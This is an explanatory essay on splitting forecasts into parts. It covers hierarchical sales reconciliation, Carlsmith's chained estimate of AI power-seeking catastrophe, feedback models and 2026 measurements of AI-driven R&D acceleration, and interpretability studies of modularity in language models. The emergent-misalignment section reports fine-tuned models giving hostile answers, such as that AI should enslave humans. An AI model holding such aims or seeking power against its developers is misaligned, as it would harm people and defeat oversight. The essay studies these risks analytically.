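Here ŷ is the list of original forecasts and ỹ the list of adjusted ones. S is a table of ones and zeros that shows which parts belong to which totals. W holds the variances of the original forecasts' errors and the covariances between them, which measure how far the errors move together. The formula adjusts the original forecasts as little as possible to make them add up, and it adjusts unreliable forecasts more than reliable ones. Among methods that leave unbiased forecasts unbiased, it has the smallest total error variance, which is the "trace" in the name.

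Suppose a retailer with shops A and B forecasts sales of 100 overall, 70 at A and 40 at B. The shops' forecasts add up to 110, which leaves a gap of 10. The typical errors are 5 for the total, 4 for A and 3 for B, and squaring them gives variances of 25, 16 and 9. If the errors are independent, each forecast changes by a share of the gap proportional to its variance. The total rises by 5, A falls by 3.2 and B falls by 1.8.

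The answer changes if the errors for the two shops are correlated with each other:

| Correlation between the errors for A and B | Total | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| −0.5 | 106.6 | 67.4 | 39.2 |
| 0 | 105.0 | 66.8 | 38.2 |
| 0.75 | 103.7 | 66.3 | 37.4 |

When the shops' forecast errors tend to cancel, the sum of their forecasts is reliable and the adjusted total moves most of the way towards it. But if the shops tend to err in the same direction, the sum is less reliable and the adjusted total stays closer to the direct forecast. The method can therefore use information about correlated errors, which someone multiplying rough guesses usually lacks. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) treats reconciliation as a form of forecast combination, and in this example the adjusted total is a weighted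 average of the direct forecast and the sum of the shop forecasts.

However, *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) shows that the method changes forecasts only when they don't add up. If the retailer forecasts sales of 120 overall, 72 at A and 48 at B, the formula doesn't change these figures, even if true sales turn out to be 100, 60 and 40. The method therefore can't correct an error common to every level.

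The other difficulty is estimating W. For a hierarchy with m series, forecasters have to estimate m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances from past errors. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (2021) describes a common remedy, shrinking the estimated covariances towards zero. Shrinking by half, for example, would turn a covariance of 6 into 3 and leave the variances unchanged. *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* (2021) calls shrinkage the most effective of the estimators that Wickramasuriya and colleagues considered. Shrinking guards against chance correlations in short records, but it also weakens real ones.

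*Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) adds that W is hardest to estimate for complex hierarchies and distant horizons. It also notes that the method minimises error on average, so it may make a particular forecast worse. In the example, if true sales are 100, the original forecast of the total was exactly right, and reconciliation makes it less accurate.

*M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) reports the results of the largest public test of forecasting in a hierarchy, the M5 competition of 2020. More than 5,000 teams forecast four weeks of daily sales at ten Walmart stores, for 30,490 combinations of product and store and for totals at 11 higher levels. There were 42,840 series in all, so W would have had about 918 million distinct entries to estimate from about five years of data.

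The winner forecast each product in each store and added up the results. Its error was 22.4 per cent lower than that of the organisers' best benchmark, which also worked from the bottom up. The runner-up scaled similar forecasts to match separate forecasts of the largest totals, so good entries used both approaches. The winner's success is poor evidence for treating the parts as independent, because its models were trained on the sales of many products at once and could pick up patterns the products had in common.

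### Splitting questions about probability

Some ways of splitting a forecast average the parts instead of multiplying them. Suppose a party has a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, and a bill has a 70 per cent chance of passing if the party wins and 20 per cent if it loses. The bill's overall chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50 per cent. If the 70 per cent estimate should have been 60, the overall forecast is only 6 points too high.

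*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by giving conditional probabilities that were then averaged into an answer. The averaged answers were more accurate, and also more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers attributed the improvement to averaging, which reduces random errors and makes extreme answers less common. But splitting a simple question can do harm if it makes the question complicated. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns that dogmatic splitting may lead to worse conclusions than unaided judgment.

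Language models can split questions in the same ways. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) built a system that breaks a question into sub-questions to decide which news articles to search for. It then forecasts the original question directly from what it finds, much as Hendry and Hubrich proposed for economic totals. The system's Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. These scores don't isolate the effect of the sub-questions, since the system also relied on retrieval, fine-tuning and averaging many forecasts.

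Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, directly compared 38 prompts on four models and found that most made almost no difference. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster starts from an initial probability and updates it for each piece of evidence, made forecasts markedly worse.

Correlated evidence is one possible reason. Suppose the initial odds of an event are one to four, or 20 per cent, and three news stories each seem to double them. The odds become two to one, or 67 per cent. But if all three stories come from one press release, the odds should double only once, giving one to two, or 33 per cent. The study doesn't establish that the models counted the same evidence more than once, and newer models may handle such prompts better.

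One model's errors across the sub-questions may not be independent either, since a gap in its training data can affect every answer. Developers can still check whether the answers contradict each other. Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how much a trader could earn from contradictions in a model's forecasts, such as a 60 per cent chance of victory for each of two rival candidates. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores. But consistent answers can share an error, as reconciled sales forecasts can. A model that gives every event and its opposite 50 per cent each would pass a check that the two add up to 100 per cent, but its forecasts would not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

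## Forecasting the long-run course of AI from separate trends

Forecasters split questions about where AI will lead over years or decades into parts. Some multiply the probabilities of successive events, and others project computing power and research separately. The parts may interact strongly, and nobody can check the answers for a long time, whereas a sales forecaster learns within weeks whether splitting a forecast helped. People have also long disputed whether intelligence consists of many small parts or a few large ones.

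### A chain of six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

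| Premise | Probability | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
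| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises it to 12 per cent. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He also regrouped the argument into three premises and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check because, as he acknowledged, he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Other analysts can divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes it a separate precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training or in use.

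### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in *the multiple stage fallacy* that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps tends to give answers that are too low. His example was Nate Silver's list of six hurdles between Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of clearing each one, or less than 2 per cent of clearing them all. After Trump had cleared four, the same method gave him a 25 per cent chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent.

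A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance of passing the fifth is higher than it looked at the start. Yudkowsky thought people rarely raise their estimates enough when they only imagine the earlier successes. They also leave out ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage.

Caution about overconfidence makes the problem worse, because forecasters who hesitate to give any stage 90 per cent can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Ten stages at 80 per cent each give 11 per cent, and twenty give 1 per cent. Yet a single stage can be as likely as 90 per cent. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the market price implied about an 80 per cent chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90 per cent chance that he would then get through the convention.

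There are good replies to this. Multiplying the stages' probabilities is valid if every stage is necessary and each probability takes the earlier stages as given. Carlsmith did condition each premise on the earlier ones, and his 5 per cent estimate deliberately covered only catastrophes involving misaligned power-seeking, not all the risk from AI. Trump's nomination is also a single case, which Yudkowsky picked when the chained forecast was already failing. And listing alternative routes can make disaster look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each make disaster about 65 per cent likely, but if the true chance of each is 5 per cent, the total is only about 40 per cent.

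Correlation causes more trouble when we combine several people's estimates. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who rated one premise as likely tended to rate the others as likely too. Suppose one reviewer gives each of three premises 90 per cent and another gives each 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives overall estimates of 73 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which average about 36 per cent. If we instead average their answers for each premise and then multiply, we get 12.5 per cent, because averaging first discards the correlation among each reviewer's answers.

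The chain also needs revising as we learn whether its early premises are true. If the first two came true and the other probabilities stayed the same, Carlsmith's 5 per cent would become 10. But the other probabilities may change too, and Silver's mistake was to assume that they wouldn't. If such systems arrived decades before 2070, for example, developers would have had less time to learn how to make them safe, so the third premise would need a new probability.

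### When the trends feed each other

Another approach projects each input to AI progress separately. Suppose developers triple the computing power they use for training every year, and better algorithms let them get the same result with a third of the computing power needed the year before. Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, then grows ninefold a year, or about 6,600-fold in four years. Projecting the trends separately treats algorithmic progress as independent of the AI systems it helps produce. If those systems helped researchers enough to double the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would contribute a ninefold gain each year instead of a threefold one. After four years, effective compute would be 81 times higher than in the separate projections.

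A simple equation shows why this link is hard to detect early. Let A be the level of AI capability and suppose that it improves at a rate that depends on itself:

dA/dt = A^b

The exponent b is the strength of the feedback. If b is 0, progress is steady however capable AI becomes. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 1.4 if b is 0.5, by 2 if b is 1 and by 4 if b is 2. Starting from A = 1:

| Time | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
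|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |

At time 0.3, a measurement error of 6 per cent is enough to confuse a b of 1 with a b of 0.5 or 2, but by time 0.9 the outcomes are far apart. The leak between the rooms of Simon's building is also hard to notice at first, but its effect levels off once the temperatures are equal, whereas this kind of feedback keeps amplifying itself. When b is 2, A becomes infinite at time 1. That can't happen, so something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, must slow growth before then, and a forecaster needs to know when.

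Economists have tried to estimate the overall strength of the feedback by breaking it into separate effects. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, describe this approach in a note (METR, 2026) on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists. Errors in the estimates of these effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that b is the product of three links. If each has a strength of 0.9, b is 0.73 and A reaches about 5 at time 2, but if each has a strength of 1.1, b is 1.33 and A reaches about 26.

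The METR researchers consider the most uncertain link to be how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They list several things that could make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they called their numerical estimates a loose first draft. A chip shortage could slow training, experiments and AI research assistants at the same time, since all three depend on computing power.

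The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes the loop in a computer model. The early version relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a skilled person. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a measure they preferred, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. They extrapolate the speed-up minus 1. When this quantity doubles from 0.5 to 1, engineers go from working 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast. The AI Futures Project explains that automated research can also change the growth rate of effective compute in the full model, an effect that separate trend lines cannot include.

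### What the 2026 measurements found

For much of 2026, the data did not settle whether AI was speeding up its own development. In the spring, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Two indexes that each combine many tests into one score gave different results, and Todd's best guess was that the one made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, contained more coding and multi-step tasks. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reported in August that it did not believe its models had reached the point of producing two years of progress in one year.

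Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different conclusion. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In a separate review of Anthropic's August report, METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

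The estimate grew as evaluators included newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documentation for two of its models put the acceleration at 1.5 or more and then at 1.7. METR got 1.9 by adding models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at the model Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

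METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called this share very uncertain and thought the overall acceleration could be a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The article adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

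Individual productivity is a poor measure of a whole company's progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that each researcher's output had at least doubled, though some colleagues disagreed. In informal polls in October, staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR gave these answers very little weight. Even if the answers were right, a company whose staff work 12 times as fast might progress only twice as fast, because research also depends on experiments and computing power.

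METR's result surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either the model's feedback was too weak or METR's figure is too high. If the total speed-up is 1.3 times, at the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone is making progress only 1.24 times as fast.

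Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Includes growing feedback? | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | No | Late 2027 |
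| Extend the speed-up that staff report | No | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | Yes | February 2027 |

All four methods rely on data from one company, much of it reported by the company itself, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than it seems.

A forecaster also can't estimate b well from a single measurement of the pace. Suppose progress took a year to reach 1.9 times its original pace. The pace would then take about another 25 months to double again if b is 0.5, 13 months if b is 1, and nine months if b is 2. To tell these values apart, the forecaster needs measurements at several dates. When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, its forecasts moved later than February 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at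 somewhat under 50 per cent, and observed that small differences in acceleration produce very different dates.

Measures of the average pace respond slowly too. If a company's pace doubled at the end of July, its average over the year to the end of October would be only 1.25 times the old rate. This matters for safety rules that apply once progress has doubled, because a company that waited for a year of data could pass the threshold months before it acted. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

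### Many small parts or a few large ones

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Their collected posts begin with Hanson's thought experiment about UberTool, a company that uses its best tools to make better tools. Hanson doubted that such a company could outgrow everyone else, because there are many useful tools, improving one usually helps only some of the others, and most improvements come from outside any single firm. His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who developed the computer mouse and wanted his team to use its own inventions to invent faster. The inventions spread around the world, but the team did not pull far ahead of its rivals.

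Hanson thought a mind's abilities come mostly from a large store of knowledge and many specialised skills. On this view, progress in AI is the sum of many small advances that firms copy from or sell to one another. The view resembles Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of separate services.

Yudkowsky's best evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have similar brains and separated only a few million years ago, yet humans build rockets. Evolution can't have given us a separate module for rocketry, so a fairly small set of changes must have improved a general ability that we apply to almost everything. An AI system that found a comparable improvement could apply it to its own design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the central issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further a system improves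 when it uses its gains to improve itself. This is roughly b in the equation. Hanson's side can answer that humans surpassed chimpanzees largely by sharing what they learned, so the advance again came from many small contributions by many people.

The disagreement is partly about hubs, which are components that many others rely on. If a mind consists of 100 equally important tools, doubling the quality of one raises the average by 1 per cent. If all 100 rely on one general component and improve in proportion to it, doubling the quality of that component doubles the quality of all 100.

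Developments since 2008 have favoured Yudkowsky on this point. One broad method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, produced systems that write code, translate and solve mathematical problems, so a better base model improves many products at once. But a general component evidently helps much more with some tasks than with others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be only about four times longer.

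Hanson's view has held up better on how advances spread. The method needed enormous investment and years of improvements by many firms, and no small team has overtaken the world in a few days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at one point described his company's lead as several months. METR also found that Anthropic's research still advances mainly through people working with AI assistance. But this evidence comes from a period when feedback was weak or only starting to strengthen, and the equation shows that such a period reveals little about what follows.

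Progress can also be fast without being lumpy. The curve for b = 2 has no jumps, yet A quadruples between times 0.6 and 0.9. Even if Hanson is right that AI improves through thousands of small steps, those steps could come faster than governments or companies can respond.

### Which questions totals can answer

Aggregate measures, such as an index of many test scores, are useful for forecasting the next few months. A forecaster can extend the index without knowing which algorithm caused each gain, much as one thermometer per room is enough once the temperature within each room has evened out. An index can also show that something has changed, as Anthropic's did, provided it includes unreleased models.

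The aggregates are much less reliable for dating an event several years away, because the date depends on b and on when a bottleneck takes effect. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because he revised his estimate of one doubling time from 5.5 months to four (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, April 2026). Forecasters can still use the aggregates to work out which future measurements would distinguish the fast scenarios from the slow ones.

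Some questions need evidence about particular systems. Even if an index doubles, we can't tell from it whether the systems it measures would seek power, which Carlsmith's argument depends on, or whether a given safeguard would stop them. We also can't tell from an average over many tasks which jobs AI will take over first, because its abilities differ so much between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't.

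People can also change the couplings between trends on purpose. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their 2027 forecasts. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. If a new frontier model arrived every six weeks, the 14-day wait would take up about a third of the time before the next one. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either delay, so forecasters who include them have to take the company's word for how long they last.

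## Whether trained neural networks divide into separable parts

Someone could try to predict how a particular AI system will respond to a new task by dividing it into weakly coupled parts, studying each part and combining the results. Developers choose a language model's general layout, but they don't design such parts. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and researchers then have to look for parts in the finished model, as biologists do in a cell.

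Most language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream, does a calculation and adds the result back. One half of a layer, called attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other half consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from what it reads, and writes to the residual stream in proportion to that number. Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, has 64 layers of 27,648 neurons, or about 1.8 million in all. Since every layer writes to the same residual stream, a neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer, so the architecture does not itself divide the network into separate parts.

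### Readable, concentrated or removable

When researchers ask whether a function such as arithmetic has its own part of a network, they can mean three things. The function is readable from a part if a simple classifier can tell from that part's activity when the model is doing arithmetic. It is concentrated there if a small share of the neurons accounts for most of the activity or influence involved in arithmetic. It is removable if switching off those neurons disables arithmetic and leaves everything else nearly intact. Switching off a component to see which abilities the model loses is called ablation.

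Only removability resembles near-decomposability, because only it tests how strongly the parts are coupled. Information can be read from a part that doesn't use it, just as a thermometer in the hall may show that the oven is on. But removability leaves out the half of Simon's theory that separates the short run from the long run, which has no obvious counterpart in a transformer. A transformer computes each token in a fixed sequence of layers, so its parts have no time to settle before they affect one another.

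### Neurons that similar tasks share

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for separate neurons for different kinds of task in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists link each of these four domains to a different network in the human brain.

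Each task had pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two problems, multiplied by how strongly a small change in that activation would shift the model from one answer towards the other. Each task's list contains the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. When two tasks came from the same domain, 12.9 per cent of the neurons on either list were on both, compared with 3.0 per cent when the tasks came from different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by this overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

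Next, while a model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of the top neurons for another task with those the neurons would have had on the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks shared a domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

This swap is harsher than removal, because it feeds the model evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to their average value or to zero. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in points, on other tasks in the same domain and on tasks in other domains:

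| Domain of the neurons | Swapped: same / other | Set to average: same / other | Set to zero: same / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The contrast between domains remains when the neurons are actually removed, but scores fall by at most 8.5 points. The model can still do most arithmetic without the neurons that matter most for a similar arithmetic task. The study is therefore good evidence that the strongest influences are concentrated by domain, but much weaker evidence that anyone could remove a domain. The result for social reasoning is also weak, because the difference in damage across the six models was not statistically significant.

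The separation is weaker when the top 5 per cent of neurons are counted instead of the top 0.1 per cent. Overlap is then 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them, and in Qwen2.5-32B the swap lowers the score by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points between them. Many weak links can matter as much as a few strong ones, so looking only at the top 0.1 per cent makes the network seem more separable than it is.

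Han and colleagues checked that similar wording in the prompts could not explain the groups. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small older model that fails the reasoning tasks, and found only the division between language and everything else. But the domains differ in their answers as well as their prompts, so neurons that help to produce a number, whatever the problem, could account for some of the overlap among arithmetic tasks.

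### Subjects that a classifier can read but nobody can detach

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) got what looks like the opposite result. They used three smaller models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and a combined total of 939,008 neurons. They measured how each neuron's activity was split between four groups of academic subjects: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. An even split would be 25 per cent each. No neuron had more than 60 per cent of its activity in any one group, yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the models' activity more than 85 per cent of the time.

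The results for languages were different. When the four groups were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons passed the 60 per cent mark. Armstrong and colleagues switched off the 2 per cent of neurons most specific to each language and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number at random. The probability that the model gave to the correct next token in the affected language typically fell by a factor of about 6 in the smallest model and 29 in the largest, but it hardly changed in the other languages.

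They attribute this to the training text. Chinese and code share few tokens with English, so training on them adjusts different neurons, whereas biology and physics questions are both in English and share much of their vocabulary. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on different mixes of text. They also call the damage across subjects flat, which is a slight overstatement. Switching off a subject group's neurons lowered scores by 12 to 18 points on that group and 3 to 8 on the others, so there was some separation.

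The neurons for code turned out to do more than code. This table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems, written in English, that each model solved:

| Neurons switched off | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
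| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

There were only 150 problems, and even random neurons moved the scores by 5 to 8 points, so the small differences mean little. The drop of 16 to 24 points for code, compared with random neurons, is too large and consistent to dismiss. Code looks removable when the test otherwise covers only English, Spanish and Chinese text, but not when it also includes mathematics. The strength of a claim that a part is separable therefore depends on which other abilities were tested.

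### How far definitions explain the conflict

Armstrong and colleagues measure a neuron's involvement by its average activity, whereas Han and colleagues measure how much it helps to distinguish one answer from another. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 9 on both arithmetic and biology questions, but stays at 9 on biology and varies between 6 and 12 on arithmetic, depending on the answer. Armstrong and colleagues would count it as shared equally, while Han and colleagues would assign it to arithmetic. A network could be full of such neurons, in which case both sets of results would be correct.

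The studies also use different categories. A biology question and a law question may both call for reading and recall, while adding numbers and judging someone's feelings probably have less in common. The smallest model that Han and colleagues used is more than three times the size of the largest in the other study. Different definitions could explain most of the conflict, but testing this would require applying both measures to the same models and tasks.

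Single neurons may also be the wrong units. Suppose one function depends on a quantity x and another on a quantity y, and two neurons have activations x + y and x − y. Switching off either neuron damages both functions. But half the sum of the activations is x, so a researcher can subtract x from both neurons, leaving y and −y, which removes the first function without affecting the second. The two functions use separate directions in the network's activity, or separate subspaces if each needs several directions, even though neither has its own neuron.

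Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such subspaces in small recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step. Each network had 256 neurons and had learned 11 simple tasks. The researchers compared two unrelated tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. Their score is the smaller intended loss in performance minus the larger unintended one, with negative results counted as zero. For example, if removing one part lowers performance on its own task by 60 points and on the other task by 10, and removing the other part lowers performance on its own task by 50 points and on the first task by 5, the score is 50 minus 10 points, or 0.40.

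In networks whose neurons level off smoothly at both extremes, dividing up the neurons scored 0.00. Allowing any set of directions at right angles to one another, as in the example with x and y, raised the score to 0.37, and allowing other angles raised it to 0.47. In networks with another common type of neuron, dividing up the neurons already scored 0.59. An analyst who looked only at neurons would have concluded that only the second type of network had parts.

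This is a proper removal test, though on tiny networks and on two tasks that should be easy to separate. In GPT-2 XL and two smaller language models, Saha and colleagues found one subspace for grammar and another for meaning. Sentences with the same grammar were mostly close together in the first, and sentences with the same meaning were mostly close together in the second. Grammar and meaning can therefore be read from different directions, but the study did not test removal, so it leaves open whether a model could lose one and keep the other.

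*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to choose the functions as well as the neurons. The algorithm sorts neurons and sample texts into matching groups so that each group of neurons is highly active on its own texts, and it penalises groups of very unequal size. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, it found groups for programming, mathematics and writing, among others. When the researchers asked for 20 groups instead of 10, separate groups for creative, formal and professional writing replaced a single writing group.

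They read this as a hierarchy of functions. But the algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one group and returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so finer groups would appear in any network. A high modularity score Q is similarly misleading when a random network could score as high. Yu, Li and colleagues' algorithm outperformed five other ways of grouping the same neurons, which is evidence that it works well, not that the groups are weakly coupled. The groups usefully show which neurons are active together, but finding out whether any group is a module would require switching it off.

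### Narrow training with broad effects

Coupling can also appear when developers fine-tune a model, or train it further on a narrow task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile. One example was the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

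The code alone was not enough to cause this. When the examples included a user asking for insecure code for a class on computer security, the fine-tuned model gave ordinary answers to other questions. Without that request, the model seems to have learned something like a character who harms people without telling them, which it could apply to any topic.

In the masking experiments, code was one of the most separable domains, yet here training on code changed how a model answered in plain English. The models were different, but the two findings would be compatible even if they were the same. Masking identifies the neurons a skill currently depends on, while fine-tuning can change any weight, and the easiest way to make harmful code more likely may be to adjust something that code shares with everything else.

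Later work located part of what is shared. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports, in models as small as half a billion weights. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, they found a single direction in the residual stream that separated harmful answers from normal ones. Removing this direction, extracted from one fine-tuned model, also suppressed most of the harmful answers in models fine-tuned on other data. Repairs can also spread beyond the examples used to make them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported that a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

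In Simon's theory, the direction works as an aggregate variable, since one number predicts a good deal about answers on unrelated topics. But it doesn't come from a weakly coupled part, and it is useful because so much of the model depends on it.

### A workspace that many functions share

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe a larger shared component in Anthropic's Claude models. They developed a technique, the Jacobian lens, that picks out the representations a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, even if it never does. They call the full set of these representations the J-space. In an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

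The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information is available to many specialised processes at once. The J-space appears to work this way. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order functions. Fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't depend on the J-space.

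So the J-space partly passes the removal test. Routine language is weakly coupled to it and still works when it is removed. But the functions that use the J-space are coupled to one another through it. If "Japan" were active there when the question was about France, the answers about capital, currency and continent would probably all be wrong. The J-space is a shared dependency, like the common supplier in a model economy, and a map that gave each function its own neurons could leave it out.

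If functions had few ways to affect one another outside the J-space, this small shared channel would serve as an interface, and researchers could follow much of a model's reasoning by reading it. But the residual stream carries a great deal besides the J-space, which gives functions many other ways to affect one another.

### Building separation in

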